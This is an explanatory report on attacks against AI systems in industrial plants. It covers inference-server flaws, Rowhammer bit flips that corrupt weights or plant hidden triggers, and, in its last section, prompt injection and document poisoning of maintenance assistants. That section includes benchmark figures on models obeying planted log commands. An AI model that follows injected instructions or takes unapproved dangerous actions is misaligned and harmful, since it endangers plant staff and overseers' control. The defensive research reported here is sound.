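The flaws' individual severity ratings indicated little about their combined effect. SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA rated two of them high and one medium. OSV's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025), the record for the oversized-request flaw, mentions only information disclosure. A plant that fixes only the flaws rated most severe could leave part of such a chain in place.

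Wiz told NVIDIA about the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix 81 days later in version 25.07. In September, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed another flaw that involved the Python backend's shared memory and could crash the server (*CVE-2025-23329*, 2025). Version 25.08 fixed this flaw.

### More flaws in 2026

The most serious Triton flaw of May 2026 let an attacker bypass authentication, the check on who is sending a request. It affected every version before 26.03. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists running code, tampering with data and stopping the service among its possible effects. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) for that month covers seven other flaws.

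Several other flaws could have let an attacker stop the server, leaving a plant without answers from its model. In February, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) described a request that an attacker could send without a password to cause an error Triton did not handle. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) for March covers three more flaws that could stop the service.

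NVIDIA's August update fixed another five flaws. Three could stop the server and two could let an attacker run code, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026). AhnLab, a South Korean security company, gives 26.06 as the fixed version, but *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026), from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre, lists only versions before 26.05 as affected. Three weeks later, the Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) reported more flaws in versions up to 26.06, so a plant that had just finished testing the August update may have had to start again.

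The language-model server vLLM had similar problems in 2026. One attack used a link to a malicious video. As in Triton, the first step relied on a careless error message, which in this case revealed memory addresses as the server prepared the video. The video then overflowed the memory set aside for decoding it. Together these flaws let the attacker run code.

GitHub's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026) notes that a default installation of vLLM has no authentication, and that the remote code execution (RCE) attack could work even if the owner required a key. GitLab lists versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1 as affected, but only on servers that run a video model.

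Two other vLLM flaws could let attackers stop the server but not run code on it. In the first, a single request with a malformed value could crash a server that used a certain connection to LMCache, a program that speeds up language models by storing data for reuse. The developers fixed this in version 0.30.0, released on 22 September. On 26 October, Ferris (2026) reported in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that strangers could use up a server's memory through Nemotron-VL, a model that reads images and text. That flaw was fixed in 0.25.0, an earlier version, so anyone who had installed the September release was already protected.

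An attacker may also be able to crash the software that monitors the server. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reports the temperature, memory use and errors of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes how researchers at the company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that published these data on the internet without a password. About a quarter also offered a debugging function that an attacker could use to exhaust the exporter's memory. If staff lost these readings during an attack on the bottle camera's server, they would find it harder to work out why answers were late.

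### Unsafe messaging code copied between projects

Large models often run on several machines that exchange messages. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted such messages without checking the sender and unpacked them with Python's pickle module. Like a malicious model file, a message could contain code, so anyone who could connect to the port that received these messages could run code on the server.

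Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly identical vulnerable code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and traces much of it to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that its developers adapted it from vLLM, and Modular borrowed code from both projects. A plant that kept SGLang as a backup for vLLM would have had the same weakness in both servers.

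Meta and Modular fixed the problem by replacing pickle with formats that carry only data, and vLLM made a newer, safe engine the default. NVIDIA kept the message system but added a check that the sender has a secret key. This blocks senders without the key, but an intruder who took over one machine that has it could probably still attack the others. When Oligo published its account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft had not fixed Sarathi-Serve, a research project.

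Oligo also found thousands of machines on the public internet that used the same messaging library, ZeroMQ, without encryption. Only some were clearly inference servers, so this count does not measure how many AI systems had the flaw.

The mistake turned up again two years after Meta's repair. In October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that LMCache unpacked messages with pickle before checking their type. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that no fixed version existed. By default, the cache server accepts connections only from its own machine. But the project's example for running LMCache on a cluster opened it to every network connection, so an engineer who used the example unchanged would have exposed the server. In the official containers, the program also ran with full administrator rights.

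### Flaws that attackers have used

CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, rather than all published flaws. In 2026 it began to include more flaws in software for running AI. A September update added seven flaws, including some in the language-model gateway LiteLLM and the web framework Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

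In November, CISA added a flaw in GPUStack, an open-source program that manages groups of GPU servers. GPUStack treated any request from its own machine as coming from the administrator. Many owners ran a reverse proxy, a program that receives web traffic and passes it on, on the same machine. This made every visitor's request appear local and gave every visitor administrator access. *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (Jack, 2026) reports that attackers used this access to register their own inference backends, which gave them remote control of the server. The attack targets the step in a request's path that selects and loads the model.

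Arghire (2026) reported in August, in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, that attackers had also used flaws to steal credentials from MLflow, which developers use to track and store models. Intruders stole access keys from LiteLLM gateways and installed cryptocurrency-mining software on them, according to Microsoft research summarised in Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure*. These intruders used flaws in LiteLLM itself, whereas the attackers in March distributed malicious versions of the package.

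The attackers' reported aims were money, credentials and control of the server, not false predictions. But a cryptocurrency miner uses processor time that the model needs, so it could delay the bottle-inspection camera's results even if the intruder didn't intend to disrupt the inspection. Each of these products has users in many industries, so the attacks are better evidence of the risks to AI servers in general than of the risks to plants in particular.

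CISA recorded no exploitation of the Triton authentication bypass on 20 May 2026, the day MITRE published the record, but that assessment could not cover later attacks. heise's *AI Tools* also reported no signs of attacks when NVIDIA patched Triton and DALI, its library for processing images and video, but added that it was unclear how administrators could recognise computers that had already been attacked.

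CISA's catalogue can also be slow to list flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The security company VulnCheck set up decoy servers with OpenEMR, a medical-records program. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks on them in 23 days. The attacks exploited eight flaws, none of which was in CISA's catalogue. A plant that waits for CISA to list a flaw before fixing it may therefore be attacked first.

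### An accidental failure at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that shows how a model's supporting files can stop the service around it. A mistake caused the outage, not an attack. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a bot. The model bases its score on a list of features, which are traits of the request. Attackers change their methods quickly, so the company produces a new list every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network.

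At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the model's list of features did not specify which database to use, and it began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features. The software had a limit of 200 so that it could reserve memory in advance, and the new list exceeded that limit.

The same file had different effects on two versions of the software:

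- **The new version** did not handle the error and crashed. Visitors to the affected websites received an error page.
- **The old version** kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots turned away many genuine visitors.

One oversized file caused missing, wrong and late results. Some answers were late because the programs that collected information about the errors used so much processor time. A zero was harder to notice than a crash because it looked like an ordinary score.

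The cause was hard to find. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the five-minute updates were sometimes good and sometimes bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page also happened to go down, although it ran on separate systems, and staff suspected a large attack. At 14:24 they stopped the updates, and by 14:30 they had sent out an earlier list and restored most traffic. The rest took until 17:06, partly because a backlog of login attempts overloaded another service.

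A plant could have a similar failure if a database change duplicated signals in the list that an anomaly detector reads. Cloudflare's planned remedies include checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and adding more switches to turn features off quickly. A plant's software could also reject an invalid list and keep using the previous one. After a restart, the software should discard requests that are no longer useful, such as those to inspect photographs of bottles that have already left the line.

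### Cloud, on-site and edge hosting

The location of the inference server affects how long an answer takes and what can interrupt it.

| Location | Delay | What could cut off the answers | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge: a small computer beside the line | Usually shortest | Failure of that computer | The plant or the device's vendor |
| On site: a server shared by several lines | Short | Failure of the server or the plant's network | The plant's staff or a contractor |
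| Cloud: a provider's data centre | Usually longest and most variable | Loss of the internet connection, or an outage at the provider | The provider maintains the hardware; the contract decides who maintains the software |

The bottle camera has 500 ms to spare, so it could probably tolerate the usual delay to a nearby data centre. But if the connection failed for two seconds, ten bottles would pass without a result from the model. NESO's solar forecast, which runs in Amazon's cloud, has much more time to spare.

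Edge hosting removes the dependence on the internet, but the computer may be too slow for the production line. Smith and Ingram note that edge devices often need lighter software as well as compressed models, so engineers have to test the speed on the device itself. Chigullapally and colleagues warn that many industrial devices also come with default passwords and limited means of updating them. A plant with 40 cameras would have 40 small servers to maintain, though an intruder who broke into one might affect only one line.

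A shared server is easier to patch and monitor, but an attack on it affects every line at once. Renting a server does not guarantee that someone else will secure it. In Lava's survey, the largest group of exposed servers was at the cloud company Voltage Park, which confirmed that its customers had installed all the exposed DCGM Exporters themselves. For a task with a short deadline, an on-site server seems a reasonable compromise if the plant has staff who can maintain it.

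### Patching and temporary protection

Chigullapally and colleagues explain that plants often have to stop a production line to install an update, so they delay updates or skip them. If the AI only gives advice, staff can usually restart its server while the PLCs continue to run the process. If the AI controls equipment, staff first have to switch that equipment to conventional control. A second server can also take over during the update if it is fast enough and has the same model and settings.

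Attackers can exploit a flaw before a plant's next maintenance stop. In VulnCheck's experiment, attacks on five flaws in OpenEMR, a medical-records program, began within 24 hours of the flaws receiving their official numbers. Attacks on a server deep inside a plant may not begin as quickly, because it is a harder target than software on the open internet. GPUStack's developers published their fix 101 days before CISA listed the flaw, which gave users plenty of time to install it, but Jack suspects that many teams set up such programs and then forget about them.

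The best temporary measure depends on the flaw:

- **Turn off the vulnerable function.** OX Security recommended disabling the video model on vLLM servers that could not be updated. A server that only answers questions about maintenance manuals would lose nothing.
- **Close the port to other machines.** JFrog advised owners of LMCache to keep its port on the local machine or a trusted network. A firewall reduces the risk, but any computer that it lets through can still attack.
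- **Change the unsafe setting.** GPUStack owners could turn off the rule that trusted local requests. Filtering out forged headers, the labels that state where a request came from, was not enough, because the owner's own proxy made a normal request look local.
- **Limit what each sender can use.** A cap on the size and number of requests would have stopped the intruder in the bottle example from building up a queue. It offers less protection against a flaw that needs only one small request.

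An update also does not remove anything an intruder has already installed. If strangers could reach a GPUStack server before the update, Jack advises treating it as possibly compromised, cancelling unknown access keys and changing the cloud passwords stored on it. Staff should also look for inference backends that nobody at the plant registered, because one of these could let the intruder back in after the update.

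## Corruption of a model's weights in memory

When an inference server loads a model, it copies the weights from the file into working memory and calculates with the copy. If the copy later changes, the file stays intact, so its hash still matches and an engineer who tests the file on another machine finds nothing wrong. Such changes can happen by accident, or an attacker can cause them with a technique called Rowhammer.

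### How reading memory can change it

Working memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with thousands of cells to a row. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Each access to a row makes cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster. If a program accesses one row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip. The program only has to read its own memory, so the permissions that keep programs out of each other's data do not prevent this.

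Modern memory chips look for rows with unusually many accesses and refresh their neighbours early. They can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers get around the protection by accessing many rows at once. Weak cells are in different places on every chip, so an attacker has to find them first and then get the victim's data stored on one.

### What one bit does to a weight

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign s, five hold the exponent E and ten hold the fraction f:

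value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, E is 14 and f is 0, which gives 2⁻¹. In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping the top bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

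A weight of 32,768 overwhelms the others in its layer, and the error spreads through the rest of the network.

Flipping one bit cannot change a quantized weight as much as it can change a floating-point weight. If the whole numbers from −128 to 127 represent weights from −1 to just under 1, then 64 represents 0.5. The worst single-bit flip turns 64 into −64, so the weight becomes −0.5.

### Flipped bits in GPU memory

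In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. On an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, they found eight flips across four memory banks. Each flip needed at least 12,300 accesses to a single row between refreshes. They then used individual flips to damage five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights.

| Model | Accuracy before | Lowest accuracy after one flip |
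|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |

The models choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. The researchers tried four flips, each on 50 different weights, and the table shows the worst results. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit and caused the losses in the table, while the other two hit fraction bits and made almost no difference.

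The attack required the attacker's program to run on the same GPU as the model, with error-correcting memory turned off. It also relied on the GPU's memory-management software reusing freed space immediately, which let the attacker place the model on a weak cell. The researchers found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

Staff would soon notice such a collapse in a model that sorts many kinds of product, but they might miss it in one that only labels bottles "cracked" or "sound". A broken model might label every bottle sound, which could be mistaken for a good day's production.

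### From flipped bits to control of the computer

Later attacks targeted page tables, which record where each program's data are in memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in these tables on an A6000 GPU and gained access to all of its memory. They then took full control of the computer, even when it had only one user. The attack worked even when the IOMMU, a hardware barrier that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, was turned on.

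They also changed a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which reduced a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The change did not alter the weights, so checking only the weights would not have detected it.

*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, and *GeForge*, by Wan, describe two other attacks from 2026 that also reach the computer's main memory from the GPU. Both require the IOMMU to be off, which is the default, according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6, the type of memory in the A6000, and found most of them vulnerable. They could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7.

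A program with few permissions could take over the whole AI server, which is a bigger problem for a plant than a damaged model.

### Hidden triggers

An attacker may prefer a corrupted model that still seems to work. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) physically flipped bits in a desktop computer's main memory so that a small pattern in the corner of an image would make a model give an answer they chose. They tested two image models on three memory modules from different manufacturers. The pattern worked about 90% of the time, and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%, down from 90 to 94% before the attack.

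The bit flips account for only part of the attack's success, since in one set of tests the pattern alone fooled the undamaged model 49 to 62% of the time. The attacker also needed a copy of the model and a map of the weak cells in that particular memory module.

Reloading the model from its file removes both the trigger and the evidence of the attack, so an investigator who loads a fresh copy will find a clean model. Staff who suspect this kind of attack should save the contents of memory before restarting the server.

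### The weak point of quantized models

A bit flip changes an 8-bit weight very little, but quantized models usually keep a few numbers at higher precision, such as the constants added to each layer's results. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, found that these numbers make the models vulnerable. In one image model, a random flip among them typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip among the 8-bit weights typically did not lower it.

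The attack can target any bit in a model's high-precision weights. The attacker needs to know the model's structure but not its weights, so further training does not make the attack plan obsolete. Tests covered four language models and six small neural networks for images and speech, under increasingly realistic conditions.

| How the bits flipped | Result |
|---|---|
| In software, at any target bit | Accuracy fell to the level of guessing in 81.5 to 100% of runs, typically after 24 flips or fewer |
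| In software, only where simulated memory had a weak cell | With one weak cell per 100 million bits, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in up to 84% of runs |
| Physically, on a real server | Median accuracy fell to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing for all ten models |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because the researchers had to find weak memory cells and place the model's data in them. The attacking program still had to run on the same computer as the model.

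Other results come only from simulation. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, used software to flip bits in a store that the language-model server vLLM uses to avoid processing the same opening text twice. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the output almost always remained fluent, though it often changed. In one answer, "Helium" became "Oxygen". A flipped bit affected every later request with the same opening text until the server discarded the stored data. Nobody has yet shown that Rowhammer can reach a chosen part of this store.

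### Dedicated devices, shared servers and accidents

In all the physical attacks above, the attacker's program was already running on the computer that held the model. A dedicated device beside a production line normally runs only software that the plant or its vendor installed. An intruder with full control of the device would not need Rowhammer, since changing the model's answers directly is much easier. Rowhammer is more useful to an attacker who controls only a program with limited permissions, such as a compromised monitoring tool.

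A shared server gives an attacker more opportunities because it may also run programs for contractors or, in the cloud, other customers. The simplest protection is to give an important model its own GPU. Some server GPUs can also divide their memory so that different users' data never share a bank. Lin and colleagues expect this would prevent one user from damaging another's model in the way they demonstrated.

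Accidental flips affect both dedicated devices and shared servers. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) lists radiation, heat and electromagnetic interference among the causes. Most accidental flips do little harm, partly because only one bit in a 16-bit weight is the highest exponent bit. In the quantized image and speech models that Abumandour and colleagues tested, 8-bit numbers made up as much as 99.8% of the stored bits, so in the best case only one random flip in 500 would hit a high-precision number.

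However, a harmful bit flip stays in memory until the device reloads the model. A device that runs for a year without a restart could give wrong answers for months. Reloading the model during routine maintenance would limit how long the errors last, with little extra effort.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let it repair small errors. On the A6000, it appears to add one byte to every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in that group and detect two, but three or more may look like a different error and lead to a wrong correction. ECC protects well against accidental errors, which mostly flip one bit at a time, and it would have stopped GPUHammer. ECC slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10% and took up about 6% of the memory, so many systems leave it off. Some GPUs do not offer it.

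ECC is no longer a complete defence against attack. In tests with ECC off, GPUHammer produced 16 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, and GDDRHammer produced 758. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) raised the rate to about 114,000 by accessing the rows next to their target much more often than the decoy rows. With so many flips, some fall in the same 16 bytes. Across four GPU models, they found 387 double flips, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two triple flips, which it can miss.

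The researchers then turned ECC on and attacked the A6000 again. About once an hour, the GPU had an uncorrectable error that stopped every program running on it until someone reset the GPU, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. A plant would lose the model's answers during that time, although this is usually safer than receiving wrong ones. The researchers also took full control of the computer with ECC on, partly because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after it detected an error.

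According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA still advises owners to keep ECC on, turn on the IOMMU, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. The same access patterns reportedly caused no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e memory tested. The GPU counts the errors it corrects, so a sudden rise can warn staff of an attack or a failing chip before an uncorrectable error occurs.

### Checking the model while it runs

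A program can also hash the weights in memory at regular intervals and compare the result with a hash it recorded just after loading a verified file. An image model with 23.5 million 8-bit weights takes up about 24 MB, so a computer that hashes 1 GB a second could check it in 24 ms. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would take 14 seconds.

The longer the interval between checks, the more damage a flip can do. If five bottles pass the camera every second and the program checks every ten minutes, up to 3,000 bottles could pass before it detects a change. Once the GPUHammer attackers had found weak memory cells, 50 attempts on a model took about 30 minutes, or 36 seconds each. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that infrequent checks are acceptable because Rowhammer is slow, and cite about 30 hours per memory bank for GPUHammer, but most of that time goes into finding the weak cells.

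Tahmasivand and colleagues developed LM-Fix for language models. It runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the numbers in the last layer with a stored reference. They flipped single random bits in software, 500,000 times for each of ten models. The table shows the range across the models. The added time assumes a check after every answer. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Length of test input | Flips detected | Added time |
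|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on the model's output. The method also detected all the published attacks the researchers tried, which flipped between 5 and 25 bits.

A plant could apply the same idea to its bottle camera by regularly running the model on a stored photograph of a cracked bottle. If the model needs 100 ms per image, one test a minute takes less than 0.2% of its time. Comparing the model's exact output numbers with a saved reference would reveal more changes than checking that the answer is still "cracked". Unlike a hash of the weights, this test could also reveal a change to the mathematics library. The reference has to come from the same hardware and software, because other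 computers may round numbers differently. An intruder who controls the whole computer could falsify both the test and the hash check.

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a monitor into the AI chip. The monitor measures how strongly each layer responds to an input, and a small classifier decides whether the pattern looks normal. In simulations with 32-bit weights, it detected 95 to 98% of bit flips in the exponent, 90 to 93% in the sign and 70 to 75% in the fraction. Answers took about 10% longer with the monitor.

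The detection rates are hard to reconcile. Of the 32 bits, 23 are fraction bits, so these rates imply that the monitor would detect about 79% of flips in random bits. In a separate test with single random flips, it detected 91%, perhaps because that test used different models. The test also had a false alarm rate of 4.2%. If this rate applied to every photograph on a line with five bottles a second, staff would receive about 750 false alarms an hour, so the plant would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

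A plant cannot add BARE-AI to its existing equipment, because the detection was tested in software and the hardware costs were estimated from a chip design. Its repair method replaces suspicious weights with the layer's average. This raised an image model's accuracy from 5.2% to 72.5%, compared with 75.3% before the attack, but a language model recovered only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% originally. Reloading the model from a verified file restores every weight exactly.

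## Language-model assistants fed by plant documents and logs

An attacker can change a language model's advice by changing the text it reads, without tampering with its weights, its server or any sensor. Some plants now use language models to answer questions using manuals, maintenance tickets, alarms and logs. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes assistants built on maintenance manuals and past work orders, and others that schedule repairs. Suppliers, contractors and members of the public write some of the text these models read.

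### From a question to an answer or an action

Suppose a technician at a waterworks asks an assistant how hot the bearings of pump 3 may run. The manual says 80 °C, but the model may never have seen that manual in training. The assistant therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the usual method:

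1. Software converts each passage in a document store into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning.
2. A retriever converts the question in the same way and selects the passages with the most similar vectors.
3. The assistant adds these passages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer.

A common measure of similarity between a question q and a passage p is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

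similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Let the question be (0.8, 0.6).

| Passage | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Manual page on replacing seals | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Manual page on bearing temperatures | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Planted note that repeats the technician's question | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.99 |

The planted note ranks first because its wording is closest to the question. If the assistant gives the model only the top passage, the model never receives the manual page.

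The model can also write a tool call, a request for other software to do something such as look up a reading in the historian or open a work order. An agent is an assistant that chooses and uses tools over several steps.

Agents also make mistakes without an attacker. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) examines failures in a test with 141 maintenance scenarios based on cooling equipment in a data centre. Some agents invented equipment identifiers and sensor readings. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of tampering until someone checks which documents the assistant retrieved.

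### Text that the model follows as an instruction

The developer's instructions, the technician's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this weakness. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, from indirect injection, in which the attacker puts the instruction in a document, email or record that the model reads later.

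A contractor's service report could include a sentence telling the assistant to close all open work orders for pump 3. If the assistant has a tool for closing work orders, someone with no access to the maintenance system can change its records. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of a standard for connecting models to tools, rates the use of untrusted documents to trigger powerful tools as the most severe risk of indirect injection.

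Logs are especially easy to write to. Software often copies a user's input into its error messages, so anyone who can cause an error can put text in the log. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as assistants that investigate faults in cloud systems. Each model read 32 log records five times, and every record contained a planted command. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. The table shows how often the first dangerous command a model issued was the planted one.

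| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told not to carry out fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Planted text that resembled a normal repair procedure was more dangerous than an obvious attack. GPT-4o ignored an entry marked as a system override in all five trials, but in all five it followed one that cited an invented operating procedure.

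Models sometimes issued dangerous commands even after recognising an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19%. Gemini removed a suspicious web address from one planted command and then issued the rest. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless records, so an assistant with too much freedom can do damage after reading an ordinary record of an old repair.

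### False documents that contain no instruction

A false manual can mislead an assistant even if it contains no commands for the assistant. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives examples of planted passages that repeat the expected question, describe the correct answer as outdated and present a false one as the latest. After reading one, GPT-4o-mini answered that a television series had six seasons, when the correct answer was four.

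At the waterworks, an attacker could plant a note that describes the 80 °C limit as outdated and gives 95 °C as the new one. A filter that looks for commands would miss the note because it contains none. The model could also reasonably treat the note as correct, because newer documents often replace older ones.

Unlike poisoned training data, a false document does not change the model's weights, so removing it from the store stops it from affecting new answers. Staff still have to find any work orders that already contain the wrong limit, especially if the assistant also retrieves past work orders.

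### The CSIRO grid scenario

Thapa and colleagues, from the Australian science agency CSIRO, describe a hypothetical attack on a grid operator's AI assistant to show how an altered document could lead to a dangerous action.

1. The assistant helps with incidents and maintenance. It retrieves text from manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor advisories and internal procedures.
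2. An attacker alters one of these sources before it reaches the assistant.
3. When the grid is under stress, the assistant retrieves the altered text and recommends an unsafe switching action.
4. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure.
5. The action puts more strain on neighbouring systems. Other tools reuse the same false information, which delays recovery.

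The scenario has no figures, but a simple example shows why the advice could look reasonable. Suppose three identical power lines carry 600 MW to a city, and each can safely carry 400 MW. A storm disconnects line A, leaving 300 MW on each of the other two. An altered vendor advisory gives each line a two-hour emergency limit of 650 MW. The assistant recommends disconnecting line B to inspect a suspected fault, because line C can apparently carry the full 600 MW. Line C would then carry 50% more than its real limit, and its protection equipment might disconnect it and black out the city.

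An operator who checks the assistant's advice against the advisory will find that they agree. The control room's own table of line ratings would reveal the error, unless someone has updated it from the same advisory. The attack also works only if the assistant retrieves the false passage when the lines are heavily loaded and an operator is willing to act on it.

### Tests on industrial tasks

Few researchers have tested these attacks on industrial assistants. One of the closest studies, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), had five models produce six kinds of industrial document, including maintenance work orders, quality-control reports and chemical hazard summaries. Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded.

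The attacks succeeded 57% of the time when hidden in a source document and 73% when added to the end of the prompt. The 57% figure is more relevant to an outsider who can only supply documents. Inserting false facts worked much better than telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, which succeeded in 48% of trials. In maintenance work orders, 97% of attempts to insert false facts succeeded.

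The attacks succeeded 84 to 90% of the time against three small open models, 56% against GPT-4o and 11% against Claude Sonnet. The paper gives the Claude Sonnet version as both 4.6 and 5. But GPT-4o accepted the false facts every time, and Claude Sonnet accepted them in 45% of trials. In one case, Claude Sonnet warned that a supplier's document contained a confidential reference number, but included the number in the warning.

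Watson and colleagues used artificial documents and counted an attack as successful if a known sign of it appeared in the output. They did not test whether an employee would have noticed the error. The three open models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how the best current models would perform.

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that unfold over several messages. Teams of five AI agents ran a simulated nuclear control room while attackers posed as managers, regulators or vendors. The researchers replayed the same 149 attacks against each of four models. Depending on the model, 8.7% to 12.1% of the attacks ended with the loss of a critical safety function.

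No attack defeated all four models, but a third of the attacks defeated at least one. Requiring several different models to agree might therefore block many attacks, though an attacker could adapt to the whole group. New attacks generated for each model succeeded more often, 24% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 38% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The plant was a simplified text simulation, so these figures are not estimates of the danger to a real reactor.

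### Restricting sources and filtering text

An operator can limit who may add manuals to the document store, and confirm a changed safety limit with the manufacturer by telephone before adding it. If the assistant shows the source and date of each passage, that helps staff notice when a contractor's note has replaced a manual page. These controls are harder to apply to tickets and logs, which are useful because they record what outsiders report or send.

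In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter for suspicious wording caught 1 of the 32 planted commands and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text when it appeared without the surrounding log entry. Separating the parts of a record that outsiders can write from the rest seems more promising. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which misleading system data led IT agents to compromise their own computer clusters. A filter that accounted for the data's structure blocked the attacks without harming normal performance.

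*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) also recommends this kind of separation, after testing GPT-4o-mini as a security analyst under 48 conditions. Summarising logs was the most vulnerable task, and some attacks still worked against all four defences tested. Separation also can't reveal a false temperature limit entered in the correct field.

Safeguards that help one model may not help another. In the nuclear simulation, ten extra safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 27% to 20%, but the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose slightly, from 36% to 39%. An operator that changes its model should therefore repeat the security tests.

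### Read-only tools and separate approval

Limiting an assistant's tools is more dependable than teaching it to recognise every attack. Shah points out that an agent that can only read logs cannot run a planted command, even if it treats the command as genuine. It can still give bad advice or reveal confidential text. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to send selected data out of the OT network, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into it.

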